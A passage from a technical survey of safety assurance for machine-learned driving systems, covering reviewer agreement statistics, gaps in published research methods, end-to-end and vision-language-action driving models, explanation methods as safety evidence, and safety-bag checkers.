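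A second indication comes from Tambon and colleagues, two of whom independently decided whether each of 1,463 papers belonged in their review. Both accepted 163, both rejected 1,000, and they disagreed on the other 300, which is a raw agreement of 79%.

Most of that agreement could have arisen by chance, because both reviewers rejected most papers. Suppose they split the 300 disagreements evenly, so that each accepted 313 papers, or 21.4%. Two people who accepted papers at random at that rate would agree on

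$$0.214^2 + 0.786^2 \approx 0.66$$

of them. The corrected agreement is then

$$\frac{0.79-0.66}{1-0.66}\approx 0.39$$

when calculated from the unrounded figures. If one reviewer alone had accepted all 300 disputed papers, it would be 0.43, so the result hardly depends on how the disagreements were split.

This is a low figure for two experts on the same review with written criteria. But it concerns which papers were relevant, which they may have found harder to judge than whether a method changes the data or the training. They were also deliberately strict about conflicts and settled each one in a meeting. Teams that classify methods could similarly have two people classify each method separately and then discuss the cases where they differ. They could count the disagreements in each category to find which categories need better definitions.

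### Where methods are dense and where they are scarce

Reviewers have counted papers in several ways, and most of the counts point to the same gaps.

| Review | Published | Papers | Dense | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | 2021 | 217 | Robustness, verification | Direct certification (14) |
| Rabe and colleagues | 2021 | 52 | Training and checking the model (32) | Specification (9), data (9) |
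| Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues | 2023 | No count | Model verification | Data management, model learning |
| *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* | 2026 | 355 | Testing and assurance (215) | Requirements (26) |

Tambon and colleagues searched seven databases for work from January 2015 to September 2020. They screened 13,464 results and kept 217 papers relevant to transport. Only 14 of these (6%) propose a way to certify a whole system, and those 14 contain few practical case studies. The other papers mostly solve a single problem, such as robustness, in a general setting.

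The many papers on robustness also provide limited evidence about cars, because only about a fifth of the datasets came from fields such as driving or aviation. The most widely used datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (general photographs).

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues do not state a search period or a number of papers, so their finding is an expert judgement. It mainly concerns AI tools that help engineers build learned components. They found many tools for verification, such as programs that generate traffic scenarios, but few for managing data or training. They also conclude more generally that data management has recurrent problems and little research.

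*Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues, 2021), an older survey, found 140 papers on machine learning and safety in selected conferences and journals from 2015 to 2020. Only 36 dealt with the safety of systems that contain learned components, while 74 used machine learning as a tool for safety analysis, for instance to study accidents. It found no papers on the safety of systems with learned components in those six years of proceedings from a leading conference on intelligent vehicles.

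The main search required a word such as "safety", "risk" or "assurance" in the title, so it could easily have missed a paper titled something like "Robust pedestrian detection in fog", which a safety team would want to read. Askarpour and colleagues also found that papers on the safety of learned components increased in 2020, so their totals are a poor guide to current numbers.

The 2026 count covers newer work, but it is about language-model agents rather than perception. Of its 355 papers, 61% address testing and assurance and 7% address requirements. The similarity to the car surveys suggests that the imbalance isn't limited to perception.

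Counts also depend on the categories. Tambon and colleagues have no category for data, so readers can't tell from their review whether methods for data are scarce. They also excluded papers that only improve accuracy, which would remove some work on better training data. A gap in a literature count is therefore a reason to search for methods under other names before concluding that none exist.

### Driving models without a separate detector

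In Bosch's 2024 list, Abrecht and colleagues cover only perception networks that learn from labelled examples, including variants that need fewer labels. They exclude recurrent networks, which carry information over from earlier inputs, and tasks with a feedback loop, in which a network's output affects what it receives next. They also assume that nobody will add a new type of sensor or change how the car combines its sensors.

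An end-to-end driving model, which turns camera images directly into a planned path, falls outside this scope because its output affects the next image. Suppose the model steers the car two centimetres too far to the right with every image. At ten images a second, the car is a metre off course after five seconds, and the camera now records a view from near the kerb. Training data from careful human drivers may contain very few such views. The model's own errors have then led to unfamiliar input, a danger that a test on separate recorded images can't reveal.

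End-to-end driving also removes a step from the SOTIF model of how failures happen. When a separate detector misses a pedestrian, tracking software or a radar may still prevent an accident. In an end-to-end car, the network outputs the path itself, so there are fewer safeguards to stop an output insufficiency from becoming hazardous behaviour.

The five methods are still useful, but most need to change. This table assumes the model learns from recorded human driving.

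| Method | Change for an end-to-end model |
|---|---|
| Label audit | The label is a driven path, so auditors have to judge whether the driver acted safely |
| Adversarial training | The loss measures errors in the path, and their effects may appear only seconds later |
| Calibration | There are no boxes to mark right or wrong, so engineers have to define an acceptable path |
| Monitor | It can still check images, but the safe reaction can't depend on the same model |
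| Hazard-derived tests | The scenes remain useful, but the simulator has to respond to the car's movements |

Some entries in the earlier schemes don't apply directly to a model that doesn't report pedestrians. A limit of 7% missed pedestrians is meaningless for such a model, and the rule that a head usually belongs to a person applies only if engineers can find both concepts inside the network. Limits on the whole vehicle's behaviour, such as how often it fails to stop for a person, still apply.

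End-to-end systems are also harder to certify. Tambon and colleagues describe a proposal for adapting ISO 26262 that advises against them, on the grounds that the standard assumes stable components, whereas a network's weights depend on the training run and the data. A separate pedestrian detector has the same problem, but engineers can retrain it without changing the rest of the car's software.

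### Explanations from a vision-language-action model

Vision-language-action models are driving models that process language as well as images. Some produce a short written reason for each manoeuvre, such as "slowing down because of a cyclist". The older lists of concerns don't cover this new kind of output, which can sound convincing even when it gives the wrong cause.

Priyadershi and colleagues examine whether such reasons, and five other kinds of explanation, could serve as evidence in a safety case. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS and three ISO documents and spread them over their seven stages. For each criterion, a method scores 2 if its form of output can satisfy the criterion fully, 1 if only partly and 0 if not at all.

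Hazard identification has four criteria, so the highest possible score is 8. One criterion asks for a chain of causes leading from a condition, such as glare, to dangerous behaviour. A structural causal model, which is a diagram of causes and effects with an estimate of each effect, scores 8. The best method that isn't based on causes scores 3. The gap is

$$\frac{8-3}{8}=62.5\%$$

The gap is 50% for data management and incident investigation. The causal methods have no advantage at the other four stages, and the written reasons do best in model development.

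These scores depend on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues take "cause" in a strict statistical sense, in which an explanation must predict what would happen if someone changed the condition. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They checked that changing any single score by one step does not change their verdicts, but leave a check by panels to later work.

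The paper also tests three of the methods on one vision-language-action model. The test used 1,996 real driving clips from an NVIDIA dataset and 39 altered copies of each, with added brightness, darkness, noise, fog, rain, blur or a partly covered sensor. It measured how far the alterations moved the planned path.

A simple comparison of clean and altered clips found an effect for all seven disturbances. The causal model linked only three (brightness, darkness and noise) to changes in the path. SHAP, a popular method that ranks inputs by their influence, put the true disturbance among its top five in 53% of the failures examined. A classifier trained to identify the disturbance from the recorded signals was right about 30% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common one.

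The method that scored best for its form of output therefore missed four of the seven disturbances. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that the right form is necessary but not sufficient. A team that filed a causal diagram under "hazard identification" would have the kind of evidence these researchers say the standards require, but could still overlook fog. The experiment covers only one model, so we can't tell from it how often this would happen with others.

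The experiment also shows that a method can belong to a category in a scheme but not work with a particular model. Grad-CAM, a common way of making heat maps, was incompatible with the model's architecture. A team that relied on such maps in its validation phase would need another method.

### A separate check on the planned path

If engineers can't explain or fully test an end-to-end model, they can add a conventional program that rejects unsafe paths. Railway engineers used this approach, called a safety bag, in the 1980s. An optimisation program proposed signalling settings, and a separate program checked that they were safe. The checker met SIL 4, the most demanding safety integrity level, so the optimisation program didn't have to.

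Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues use this example to explain the technology classes of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which they describe from a draft. Class II covers AI that doesn't meet existing safety standards on its own but is acceptable with additional measures such as a safety bag. In Class III, the available measures aren't enough. Adding a good enough checker could therefore move the driving model from Class III to Class II without any change to the model itself.

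A checker for a car is much harder to write than one for railway signals, because signalling has fixed rules and a closed environment. Engineers can formally specify some driving rules, such as when it is safe to overtake, but not everything that can happen on an open road. The checker may also need a learned detector to find pedestrians, and that detector would itself need safety assurance. If the checker rejects too many safe paths, it causes sudden braking, which is also a hazard. Tambon and colleagues add that the approach helps only if the checker is easier to certify than the network it supervises.
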